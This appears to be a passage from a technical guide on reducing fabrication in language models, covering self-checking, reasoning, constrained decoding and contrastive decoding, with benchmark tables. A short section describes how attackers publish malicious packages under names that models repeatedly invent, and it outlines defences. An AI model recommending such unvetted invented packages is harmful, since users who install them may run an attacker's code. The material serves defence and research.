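3. It answers each question in a separate request that leaves out the draft.
4. It rewrites the draft to agree with those answers.

The separate requests matter because a model that can see "£40 million" in its draft may repeat it. But they provide no new evidence. In the original method, the model answers the checking questions from memory, so it can confirm its own mistake. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns of this in specialised fields such as engineering. When a source exists, the developer can include it in every checking request. The model then has to look for the cost in the passage, which doesn't give one.

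Checking can also make an answer worse. Huang cites tests on reasoning tasks in which a second attempt without outside feedback kept old errors or introduced new ones. Even when a revision draws on evidence, it may discard too much of the draft. Huang also reports a comparison of two editing systems that revised the same drafts using the same retrieved text. One raised the support score by 12.9 points but fully preserved the draft's original intent in only 16 per cent of cases. The other raised the score by 8.0 points and preserved the intent in 90 per cent.

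Some published tests of self-checking give the model too much help to count as evidence. In *Improving the Reliability of LLMs* (2025), for example, the self-verification prompt included the correct answer from the dataset, which no user would have. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) provides better evidence, but it trains models to verify their own answers rather than relying on prompting alone. The trained models made fewer errors than the originals and kept substantially more correct answers than models trained with a rival method.

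### How reasoning can reduce fabrication

Chain-of-thought began as a prompting technique, but reasoning models now write out intermediate steps by default. Adding "think step by step" to their prompts achieves little. It raised GPT-OSS-20B's recall of facts by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two question sets, according to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), and it lowered mathematics scores for three models. Whether the model reasons at all, and for how long, matters more.

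Reasoning can help a model recall facts it has stored but can't produce directly. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the text leading up to the fact and asked it to supply the missing name or date. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts by this measure. But without reasoning, frontier models failed on 25 to 33 per cent when asked ordinary questions in several wordings. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts that they couldn't produce directly.

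Part of this benefit comes from extra computation. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA was 26.2 per cent, against 20.6 per cent with no reasoning. Real reasoning raised accuracy further, because it brings up related facts. The model could not correctly name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but did so after listing the kings in order. It also answered correctly with reasoning switched off when the researchers gave it the earlier kings from that list.

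A model can also use its reasoning to split a question into parts. To name the Pink Floyd album released in the year Picasso died, it first has to find the year. FRAMES is a set of questions that often need several steps like this. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered 15 per cent of the questions correctly with almost no reasoning and 65 per cent with a low level of reasoning. Wrong answers also rose, from 10 to 15 per cent, because it attempted many more questions.

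*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that reasoning first also made Qwen3 models better at locating and correcting false passages. They answered "uncertain" less often too, which is an improvement only if the verdicts they gave instead were right.

### How reasoning can add fabrications

The intermediate steps can be false, and the answer then builds on them. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On the corrected SimpleQA, 41.4 per cent of answers were right when all the checked facts were true, compared with 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. Some of this gap arises because hard questions produce both false steps and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

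Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, describe a case where reasoning led to a factual error. A Qwen3 model correctly answered "Australia" without reasoning when asked which country administers Christmas Island. When it reasoned, it confused the island with British territories and answered "the United Kingdom".

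Longer reasoning can also lead a model to answer when it should abstain. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-20B's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 points as it reasoned for longer, and 95 per cent of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined. In one case it began with "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details and ended by giving the wrong date with fair confidence. More computation can't supply a fact that the model never learned, though it can help the model find one it has stored.

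False premises cause a similar problem. A user might ask who repaired the Kestrel Bridge after the fire of 1995, when the passage mentions no fire. A model that tries to find the repairer has already accepted that there was a fire. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on terms and entities that don't exist. Reasoning models were more likely than others to abstain when asked whether such a thing existed, but they fabricated substantially more when asked for its meaning, date or place. A larger reasoning budget did not increase fabrication. GPT-OSS-20B fabricated less at medium effort than at low, although it often exceeded the length limit at medium and high effort.

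Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models were on average 24 per cent worse at abstaining than the ordinary models they were trained from. The reasoning models' intermediate steps often included doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have some internal recognition that a problem can't be solved, but leave this out of their answers. These findings give developers a reason to put the instruction to abstain next to the instruction for the final answer.

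### Reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts

Long answers give a model more opportunities to make errors. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) used VeriScore to compare two reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six long-form benchmarks. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks, and the last column shows how often a GPT-4o judge preferred the reasoning model's answer to its counterpart's.

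| Model | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55% |

Both reasoning models had lower precision on every benchmark. QwQ-32B also included more correct information, so some of its loss in precision may come from giving more detail. On LongFact, which asks for answers of several paragraphs, it gave nine more supported claims per answer than Qwen 2.5 32B, but it also gave roughly 33 unsupported claims, compared with roughly 12 for Qwen. Extra detail can't explain DeepSeek R1's lower precision, because R1 gave fewer supported claims than V3. The judge still preferred both reasoning models overall, so a preference score alone would not have revealed their lower precision.

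These figures don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models in each pair also had different training. Chen and colleagues suspect that training aimed at mathematics and code neglected factual accuracy. Their later experiment supports this explanation. When they rewarded a smaller reasoning model for factual precision, it became far more precise than the non-reasoning model it started from. The comparison is therefore good evidence about QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, both now old, but weak evidence that switching on reasoning causes fabrication.

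### The same model with reasoning on and off

Testing the same model with reasoning on and off ensures that differences in training don't affect the comparison. The next table shows Zhao and colleagues' results on SimpleQA. For the GPT-5 models, "off" means minimal reasoning effort, at which they used no reasoning tokens. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Reasoning | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Error among answered |
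|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Off | 20.1% | 24.5% | 45% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | On | 41.4% | 14.9% | 56% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | Off | 15.0% | 82.4% | 97% | 85% |
| GPT-5 mini | On | 22.1% | 40.6% | 63% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 12.6% | 29.1% | 42% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 22.4% | 48.1% | 71% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Off | 23.0% | 37.5% | 61% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | On | 25.9% | 46.3% | 72% | 64% |
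| Qwen3-8B | Off | 3.8% | 77.1% | 81% | 95% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 3.3% | 30.0% | 33% | 90% |

Reasoning clearly helped GPT-5, which gave twice as many correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave many more wrong answers with reasoning, mainly because it attempted more questions, and its error rate among the questions it answered barely changed. Qwen3-8B made far fewer errors because it abstained more, but it didn't recall any more facts. The share of wrong answers alone would therefore make reasoning look harmful for Gemini and extremely effective for Qwen. The Claude result is harder to attribute to reasoning than the others, because the prompt used with reasoning also told the model to use its whole reasoning budget.

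Reasoning can raise average accuracy while making many correct answers wrong. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3 models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with and without reasoning. For the 8-billion-parameter model, reasoning corrected the answers to 11.7 per cent of the questions and spoiled 7.5 per cent, a net gain of about 4 points. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it corrected 10.2 per cent and spoiled 6.3 per cent. The models sampled their answers at random in both modes, so some of these changes would also occur between two runs in the same mode.

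In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on evidence in the prompt, which is closer to the bridge task. They asked about simulated rooms and objects whose true state a program tracks. When the answer was in the current description, reasoning reduced errors from 3.7 to 1.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 2.8 to 1.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the models had to predict the result of an action, errors rose with reasoning, from 20.1 to 25.2 per cent for Opus and from 19.7 to 24.0 per cent for Sonnet. Across all questions, both models did about half a percentage point worse with reasoning. Reasoning would therefore probably help a model read a date from the bridge passage, but it may not help with questions that require working out consequences.

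### How a weak baseline inflates a gain

These effects are large enough to change how good a new method looks. Wang and colleagues developed MARGO, a training method meant to stop reasoning from spoiling correct answers. It raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on six question sets to 25.5 per cent, which is 5.2 points above the original model without reasoning, 2.7 points above the same model with reasoning, and 2.2 points above a model trained on the same data with ordinary reinforcement learning. If they had reported only the first comparison, MARGO's gain would have looked more than twice as large as the 2.2 points its particular training method added.

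A baseline can also be weak because it doesn't let the model abstain. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) compares a self-questioning prompt that lets the model decline to answer with direct and chain-of-thought prompts that require an answer to every question. If the model makes fewer errors with the self-questioning prompt, the permission to decline could account for some or all of the difference.

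*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* combines an instruction to abstain with a separate gate that can withhold an answer. Together they cut fabrication from between 30 and 50 per cent with the plain prompt to between 0 and 4 per cent, but the instruction alone achieved most of that reduction. It brought the rate to zero on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and to 6 per cent on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the gate lowered to 4 per cent. The gate was more useful in a separate test without any context, where GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the instruction only 62 per cent of the time and the gate produced abstention in at least 98 per cent of cases.

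## Requiring terms and restricting names during decoding

A model can fail to follow a prompt that tells it to stay within the passage, but the decoding program enforces a hard constraint as the model writes. Gârbacea and Mei (2022), in *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?*, define a constraint as a testable condition on the output and call it hard if text that fails the test cannot appear. Soft constraints only make suitable text more likely, and the next section covers methods that use them.

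Hard constraints can restrict the output to permitted strings, such as the names in a register, or require it to contain certain terms. On the bridge question, a restriction can stop the model from naming an engineer who isn't in the register, and a required term can stop it from leaving Halvorsen out. Requiring terms therefore mainly prevents omissions. It reduces fabrication only when the correct name replaces one the model would have invented.

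### Masking tokens with a prefix tree

Suppose a form has the field "Designer:", and a register of engineers lists Ines Halvorsen, Ines Okafor and Isambard Kowalski. The developer permits these three names and the phrase "not stated". The program stores them as a *prefix tree*, in which entries that begin with the same token share a branch. For simplicity, each word here is one token:

```
Designer:
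├── Ines
│   ├── Halvorsen → end
│   └── Okafor → end
├── Isambard
│   └── Kowalski → end
└── not
    └── stated → end
```

Decoding then repeats a short loop:

1. The model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary.
2. A checker finds the current position in the tree and reads off the branches that leave it.
3. The program sets every other logit to minus infinity, which gives those tokens a probability of zero. This step is called *masking*.
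4. The softmax rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. The decoding rule picks a token, and the checker moves along that branch. At the end of a name, the only choice left is to stop.

| Token after "Designer:" | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.80 | 0.889 |
| Isambard | 0.05 | 0.056 |
| not | 0.05 | 0.056 |
| All others | 0.10 | 0 |

Masking divides each permitted probability by the total of the permitted probabilities, 0.90. If the model picks "Ines" and then gives "Halvorsen" a probability of 0.90 and "Okafor" 0.02, masking divides both by their new total, 0.92, which raises them to 0.978 and 0.022.

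*GRAFT* (2026) uses the same loop to generate identifiers for scientific papers. At every step, its program builds a mask over all 128,256 tokens, however few branches the tree allows. Looking up those branches takes negligible time compared with running the model.

Large lists are practical too. De Cao, Izacard and colleagues (2020), in *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval*, trained a model to read a text with one name marked and write the title of the matching Wikipedia article. Their tree of about 6 million titles took up 600 MB. The model's average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on six datasets was 79.6 without constraints, 85.1 when it could write only real titles, and 88.8 when it chose from a short list of candidates for each name. The task suits constrained decoding unusually well because the right answer is always a title.

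A program can also apply a constraint to just part of the output. In a second task, De Cao and colleagues had the model copy a document and insert links. Outside a link, it could only copy the next word or open a new link, and the tree of titles applied only inside a link. *Low-Hallucination and Efficient Coreference Resolution with LLMs* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also uses constrained decoding, because models that identify which expressions in a text refer to the same thing sometimes write text that the input doesn't contain when they have no constraint.

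A prefix tree can hold only a finite list, so for code or nested data, developers write a *grammar*, a set of rules that describes every permitted output, and a parser serves as the checker. The structured outputs that OpenAI and Anthropic offer serve a similar purpose. A grammar might require "Opened:" followed by a date, but it would accept both "14 May 1987" and "14 May 1991", whichever is correct. The rule must restrict the content as well as the form to prevent a wrong year.

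### Searching for an answer with the required terms

Masking alone handles required terms badly. A program could prevent the model from stopping until "Halvorsen" appears, but the model might keep generating text without ever writing the name. The program could also insert the name at a fixed point, but it might make no sense there. A better method tries the name at several positions and keeps the most probable complete answer.

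Hokamp and Liu (2017) introduced grid beam search in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search*. The method groups partial answers by length and by how many required tokens they contain. At each step, it can extend a partial answer with any token the model predicts or start a required term. Once it starts a term of several tokens, it must finish that term before adding any other token. An answer can end only when it contains every required term.

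The grid needs a separate beam for each number of required tokens a partial answer can contain, from zero up, so ten required tokens need 11 beams. An earlier method by Anderson and colleagues (2017) keeps a beam for every combination of terms, or up to 1,024 beams for ten terms. *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation* (Post and Vilar, 2018) describes a method that keeps a single beam of fixed size and divides its places among "banks", each holding partial answers with the same number of required tokens.

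Here is one step of dynamic beam allocation on the bridge question, with made-up probabilities. The required terms are "1987" and "Halvorsen", and the beam has three places. It currently holds:

- A: "The Kestrel Bridge opened in", with probability 0.40 and neither term
- B: "The bridge was designed by", with probability 0.20 and neither term
- C: "Halvorsen designed the Kestrel Bridge", with probability 0.01 and one term

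The program collects the three most probable extensions overall, every extension that adds a missing term, and the most likely next token for each partial answer. After it removes duplicates, eight candidates remain:

| Candidate | Probability | Terms included | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| B + "Ines" | 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 | 0 | Yes |
| A + "May" | 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04 | 0 | No |
| A + "1987" | 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 | 1 | Yes |
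| B + "Halvorsen" | 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 | 1 | No |
| C + comma | 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004 | 1 | No |
| B + "1987" | 0.20 × 0.0005 = 0.0001 | 1 | No |
| A + "Halvorsen" | 0.40 × 0.0001 = 0.00004 | 1 | No |
| C + "1987" | 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 | 2 | Yes |

Ordinary beam search would keep the three most probable candidates: A + "1987", B + "Ines" and A + "May". Dynamic beam allocation gives each bank one place, so it keeps the best candidate with no terms, the best with one and the best with two. "Halvorsen designed the Kestrel Bridge 1987" is clumsy, but keeping it ensures that the search has an answer with both terms. A few steps later, "The Kestrel Bridge opened in 1987 and Ines Halvorsen designed it" can replace it. If a bank has no candidates, its places go to neighbouring banks.

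Post and Vilar tested the method on English-to-German translation, requiring words taken from the human reference translations. It took about three times as long as unconstrained decoding, however many words they required. With three random words per sentence and a beam of ten, BLEU, which measures overlap with the reference, rose from 22.3 to 26.7. Some of that gain is automatic, because the required words come from the reference. But the method usually put the words in sensible places, and their positions correlated strongly with those in the reference (0.82). With four random words and a beam of only five, BLEU fell below the score for unconstrained decoding.

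Grid beam search tends to leave rare words until last. It ranks each partial answer against others that contain the same number of required terms, and those with a common word usually have higher probability. *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (Papay and Klinger, 2026) corrects for this by adding the estimated log-probabilities of the missing terms to each partial answer's log-probability. If "1987" typically has probability 0.05 and "Halvorsen" 0.001, an answer missing only "1987" loses 3.0, while one missing only "Halvorsen" loses 6.9. On sets of related everyday words, the correlation between a word's frequency and its position shrank from −0.28 to −0.06. The correction added almost no time, but generating each text took more than three minutes with or without it.

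Lu, West and colleagues (2020), in *NeuroLogic Decoding*, allow more flexible requirements, built from "and", "or" and "not". A developer could write:

(1987 or "nineteen eighty-seven") and (Halvorsen) and (not 1991)

Each pair of brackets is a clause. Before the model writes "Halvorsen", the second clause is unsatisfied but still possible, and afterwards it is permanently satisfied. The third clause holds until the model writes "1991", and then it has permanently failed. At each step the program works as follows:

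1. It discards partial answers with a permanently failed clause, along with those that rank low on probability or on the number of satisfied clauses.
2. It groups the rest by which clauses they have permanently satisfied, so an answer with only "1987" doesn't compete directly with one that has only "Halvorsen".
3. It takes the best answers from each group in turn until the beam is full, with a small bonus for answers partway through a required phrase.

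NeuroLogic returns the most probable answer among those that satisfy the most clauses. Unlike grid beam search, it can therefore return an answer that lacks a required term.

### Where the terms come from

The most reliable terms come from a user who knows the answer. Hokamp and Liu simulated a translator who supplied up to three missing words in each round of corrections. After three rounds, English-to-German BLEU rose from 18.4 to 43.9. They also built a terminology automatically from phrases that regularly occurred together in existing translations of software text. Requiring those terms raised BLEU by about 2 points for German and French and almost 14 for Portuguese.

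When a model answers from documents, a program can extract names, dates and numbers from the source, but it may not be able to identify which ones belong in the answer. Suppose the bridge passage also mentioned that Karl Voss cut the ribbon. If the program required every name, an answer about the designer would have to include Voss, and the model might credit him with the design. Post and Vilar saw a mild form of this problem when they required the word "weak" in a sentence whose meaning it didn't fit, and the search placed it haphazardly.

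A restriction does harm when the list of permitted names lacks the right one. If the register omitted Halvorsen, "Okafor" would be the only permitted surname after "Ines", and masking would raise its probability from 0.02 to 1, making the model look certain. Developers should therefore record the permitted tokens' total probability before rescaling, because a total as low as 0.02 suggests that the list is wrong.

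The list also needs an option that lets the model abstain. If the passage doesn't say how much the bridge cost and the program permits only numbers from the passage, the model has to give 14, 1987 or four as the price. *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024) describes a model that can abstain when extracting facts from text. At the first step, the model can return an empty answer or begin an entry, and the trees of permitted Wikipedia titles and Wikidata relations restrict its output only if it begins an entry.

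### False sentences that satisfy every constraint

The sentence "Ines Halvorsen opened the Kestrel Bridge on 14 May 1987" contains both required terms, and every name and date in it comes from the passage. But the passage credits Halvorsen with designing the bridge, not opening it, so the sentence contains a fabrication. "Ines Halvorsen did not design the bridge that opened in 1987" also meets these constraints, even though it contradicts the passage.

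Hard constraints only check which words appear, so a sentence can satisfy them and still relate those words falsely. Narrow fields reduce this risk, because a name after "Designer:" can be read as only one claim, but the model can still choose the wrong name from the list. A developer should therefore score the claims in constrained answers like any others, and not treat the presence of the right terms as evidence of faithfulness.

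### Why step-by-step masking distorts the output

Masking can also make a permitted but very unlikely answer common. Suppose the passage is buried in a long prompt, and the model favours the famous engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel. After "Designer:", it gives "Isambard" probability 0.9 and "Ines" 0.1. The only permitted continuation of "Isambard" is "Kowalski", with probability 0.01. After "Ines", the permitted surnames have a combined probability of 0.9. This calculation leaves out "not stated".

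Both first names can begin a permitted name, so the mask removes neither, and the system samples "Isambard" 90 per cent of the time. "Kowalski" is then the only permitted surname. The system therefore names Isambard Kowalski in nine answers out of ten, although the model gave that full name a probability of only 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9 per cent.

The alternative is to let the model write freely and look only at the answers that turn out to be permitted:

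P(Isambard and permitted) = 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009

P(Ines and permitted) = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090

P(permitted) = 0.009 + 0.090 = 0.099

P(Ines, given permitted) = 0.090 / 0.099 ≈ 0.91

Among permitted answers, 91 per cent begin with "Ines", compared with 10 per cent under masking. In general, the correct probability of a next token x is proportional to

p(x) × g(x)

where p(x) is the model's probability for the token and g(x) is the chance that a free continuation from it ends in a permitted output. Masking treats g(x) as 1 whenever it is above zero. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give an example with 17 permitted strings of five binary digits, only one of which begins with 0. If the model finds all strings equally likely, that one should appear 1 time in 17, but under masking it appears half the time.

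Beam search can avoid much of this distortion if the program removes forbidden tokens without rescaling the probabilities of the rest. "Isambard Kowalski" then keeps its original score of 0.009 and ranks below a more probable name that begins with "Ines", as long as the beam keeps both openings. This may explain why De Cao and colleagues got better results without rescaling.

### Correcting the distortion

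*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes the simplest remedy, *rejection sampling*, which lets the model write freely, discards any output that breaks the rule and tries again. The accepted answers follow the correct distribution. In the example, this method needs about ten attempts per answer (1/0.099), but it would need about 10,000 if only one output in 10,000 were valid.

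Other methods use failed attempts to adjust later ones, or back up after an error. ASAp, a resampling method by Park and colleagues (2024), lowers the probability of openings that led to invalid outputs. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) compares methods by how far they back up. Masking goes back only to just before the error, ASAp returns to the beginning, and the paper's own method usually returns to a recent token where the model was uncertain.

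*Lookahead* estimates g(x) before choosing a token. Özgü and colleagues trained a small predictor, SHIM, to do this. They collected 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar, recorded which were valid, and fitted the predictor to the parser's state and the next token. Fitting took at most five minutes. During decoding, the program adds the logarithm of the prediction to each permitted token's logit.

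SHIM was tested with a 7-billion-parameter model on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers and on four SQL queries. The table gives the average time per output.

| Method | Binary-number formulas | SQL queries |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 2.97 s | 3.86 s |
| SHIM, simpler full version | 2.52 s | 4.78 s |
| ASAp | 16.62 s | 80.44 s |

This version of SHIM came closer to the correct distribution than masking did on 12 of the 14 grammars and three of the four queries. ASAp did worse than masking on 11 of the 14 grammars, but the researchers stopped it after 100 samples per grammar because running it to convergence would have taken too long. On the full SQL grammar, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one output.

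Another option, if the developer can train the model, is to keep the mask on during reinforcement learning. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this and rewards complete outputs, so the model learns which permitted tokens lead to good results.

Correcting the distortion restores the model's original relative probabilities for the permitted answers, so if the model assigns the highest probability to a wrong name among them, the corrected system will too.

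### Required words by prompt and by decoder

*Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2024) compares prompting with lookahead on CommonGen, a set of tasks that ask for a sentence containing several everyday words, such as "dog", "run" and "field". Every prompt listed the required words and included two examples. With lookahead, the model drafts a short continuation for each likely next token, and the program keeps the token whose continuation includes the most required words. The table shows the share of sentences that contained every required word.

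| Model | Greedy decoding | Beam search | Lookahead | Cost of lookahead relative to greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | 60.8% | 63.7% | 93.1% | 8.6 times |
| Bloomz-7.1B | 88.3% | 82.6% | 96.4% | 8.9 times |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 85.7% | 88.0% | 96.2% | 9.0 times |

Lookahead helped most in cases where the prompt was least effective. A version in which a small model drafts the continuations and the large one checks them reached 93.0 per cent with Qwen, using about a third of the computation of full lookahead.

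The comparison lacks an important baseline: sampling up to nine answers and keeping the first that contains all the required words. Checking for missing words takes almost no compute, so this method would use no more compute than lookahead and might do as well.

NeuroLogic also made large gains with older models such as GPT-2. It raised the share of required words in the output from 82.2 to 97.7 per cent when GPT-2 was trained on the task, and from 8.3 to 96.0 per cent when it was not. But CommonGen tests whether models can describe plausible everyday scenes, not whether they report facts from a source, so none of these results shows that requiring certain words reduces fabrication.

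Evidence from summarisation would be more relevant, since a summary should be faithful to its source. The survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) includes required-term decoding among methods for improving faithfulness, but the improvements it reports for the technique are in correcting translations, adapting them to a subject area and captioning images. A developer who wants to require source names in summaries should therefore count unsupported claims with and without the requirement.

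### Library calls in generated code

Code seems well suited to restriction, because a function either exists in a library or doesn't. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, found that models used non-existent library features in 8.1 to 40 per cent of responses to tasks that needed libraries. To prevent this, they built a grammar from *docstrings*, the descriptions that programmers include with their functions. The grammar restricted only library calls.

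The experiment used three small models on three sets of Python tasks. In the table, "invented" is the percentage of programs that failed with an error typical of a non-existent library feature, and "correct" is the percentage that passed the tests. Each cell gives the result without the grammar, then with it.

| Tasks | Model | Invented | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | Gemma2 2B | 10.4 → 12.6 | 5.9 → 6.3 |
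| DS-1000 | Granite 3B | 10.4 → 6.7 | 8.9 → 6.5 |
| DS-1000 | Qwen3 8B | 6.7 → 6.6 | 34.2 → 29.9 |
| ODEX | Gemma2 2B | 5.4 → 4.8 | 23.5 → 20.8 |
| ODEX | Granite 3B | 8.9 → 8.2 | 18.0 → 18.6 |
| ODEX | Qwen3 8B | 6.0 → 4.4 | 33.2 → 28.3 |
| BigCodeBench | Gemma2 2B | 22.2 → 18.1 | 10.0 → 11.5 |
| BigCodeBench | Granite 3B | 18.4 → 21.2 | 16.0 → 12.7 |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen3 8B | 7.6 → 8.2 | 40.9 → 38.5 |

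The grammar reduced invented features in six of the nine comparisons, but it also reduced correct programs in six. Qwen3 8B, the strongest of the three models, wrote fewer correct programs on every set. The grammar also raised the average response time from 22.3 to about 34.8 seconds.

Incomplete docstrings explain part of the loss, because a grammar built from them can forbid valid code. For example, the grammar treated the real data type `tf.int32` as an error. It also missed some fabrications. When a program imported `CountVectorizer` directly, the grammar didn't connect the tool with its library and allowed a parameter that doesn't exist.

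Preventing invented names may not be enough to solve the task. When asked for a horizontal stem plot, a model without the grammar used an invented parameter. Adding the grammar restricted it to real parameters, but its answer was still wrong.

### Invented package names

An invented function usually causes an error, but an invented package can give an attacker access. Miranda-Pena and colleagues cite tests by Spracklen and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4 Turbo invented packages 4 per cent of the time and CodeLlama 7B 26 per cent. Greedy decoding did not prevent the problem, so random sampling is not the only cause.

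The attack depends on models inventing the same package name repeatedly. An attacker notices such a name and publishes a malicious package under it in a public registry. When a model later recommends the package, a user who installs it may run the attacker's code.

A prefix tree of approved package names can block an invented name as the model writes it. The list should contain only packages that someone has reviewed, not everything in the registry, because an attacker may have registered the invented name there. The restriction has to cover both installation commands and import statements. If a developer can't control decoding, a program can check the finished code against the same list before anything is installed.

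### Training a model to copy from its source

A developer can also train a model to prefer copying instead of enforcing it during decoding. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) first examined six models' answers to 839 questions about supplied texts. They found that models that copied more from the texts tended to fabricate less. Because this correlation doesn't show that copying was the cause, they then trained models to copy.

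They measured copying in two ways. Copy coverage is the share of the answer's words that belong to fragments from the source. Copy density is the sum of the squares of the fragments' lengths divided by the length of the answer, so it gives more weight to long fragments. "The Kestrel Bridge opened on 14 May 1987" is one fragment of eight words, so its coverage is 1 and its density is 64/8, or 8. "Halvorsen designed four lanes of traffic" also has a coverage of 1, though the passage doesn't support it. It joins fragments of two and four words, so its density is (4 + 16)/6, or about 3.3.

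The first stage of the method prompts the model for answers that copy a lot of text from the source. One prompt selects and orders source sentences, another adds short links between them, and a third has the model revise its draft until it copies enough. Automatic checks then filter the answers for faithfulness, copying, relevance and fluency, and a judge ranks them. The second stage trains the model on pairs of answers with *direct preference optimisation*, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other.

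Prompting Qwen2.5-72B to select and order sentences, without additional training, gave an average faithfulness score of 91.7, compared with 81.6 for a prompt that asked for citations. However, automatic scorers favour copied text, which may explain part of this gain.

Accuracy after training is better evidence. FaithEval includes passages that contradict common knowledge and scores an answer as correct if it follows the passage. The trained Llama-3-8B scored 92.8 per cent, against 80.2 for the best competing method. For Mistral-7B the figures were 89.3 and 77.1, and for Llama-3.1-8B they were 92.6 and 68.1.

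The researchers used 365 questions with passages, which produced about five pairs each, or roughly 1,800 in all, while the best competitor for the first two models used 18,000 samples. Of the 365 questions, 241 came from FaithEval itself. The researchers removed those items from the test, but the models had still been trained on the same kind of question, which may account for some of their lead.

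Training also helped when the passages were accurate. On questions that required several steps of reasoning, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 71.2 to 91.9 per cent.

A high score on FaithEval's altered passages means the model repeats its source even when the source is wrong. Long and colleagues warn that their method can reproduce biased or incorrect material word for word. Given a bridge passage with the year changed to 1991, a model trained this way should answer "1991", which is correct only if the passage is treated as the authority.

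## Shifting word probabilities toward the source

*Contrastive decoding* compares two predictions at each step, made under conditions that differ in one respect, such as whether the prompt contains the source. It then raises the probability of the tokens that the preferred condition makes more likely. The developer does not need to know in advance which date is right, as they would to require "1987" or forbid "1991". The method requires access to the logits.

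### Comparing two predictions

Let p₊(w) be the probability of token w in the preferred prediction and p₋(w) its probability in the reference prediction. In their survey, Wang and colleagues define contrastive decoding by a score equivalent to this one:

s(w) = (1 + α) log p₊(w) − α log p₋(w)

The developer chooses the strength, α, and a softmax turns the scores back into probabilities. Each token's new probability is p₊(w) multiplied by (p₊(w) / p₋(w))^α, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. An α of 0 leaves the preferred prediction unchanged. With an α of 1, a token three times as likely in the preferred prediction as in the reference has its weight tripled before rescaling.

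*Context-aware decoding*, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced, takes the model with the passage as the preferred prediction and the same model without it as the reference. The contrast therefore isolates the influence of the passage. Suppose the bridge passage is buried in a long prompt, and the model has somehow learned in training that the bridge opened in 1991. Only the two years matter:

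| Year | With passage | Without passage | Weight at strength 1 | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 (right) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45² / 0.05 = 4.05 | 0.93 |
| 1991 (wrong) | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.55² / 0.95 = 0.32 | 0.07 |

Without the contrast, greedy decoding with the passage would pick "1991". The passage made the correct year, "1987", nine times as likely, but that wasn't enough to put it first. The contrast amplifies that change, and at strength 0.5 the probability of "1987" would reach 0.76.

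Ratios become unreliable for rare tokens. The word "lanes" occurs in the passage, so after "opened in" it might have probability 0.001 with the passage and 0.0000001 without it. Its weight would be 0.001² / 0.0000001, or 10, and the sentence would read "The Kestrel Bridge opened in lanes". The usual safeguard is a *plausibility limit*, which keeps a token only if

p₊(w) ≥ β × (the highest p₊ of any token)

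With β at 0.1, a token needs a probability of at least 0.055 here, so both years remain candidates and "lanes" is excluded. The limit also changes the output by itself. At β = 1 only the most probable token remains, which is greedy decoding, and even a small β makes sampling less random.

### When the passage is wrong or lacks the answer

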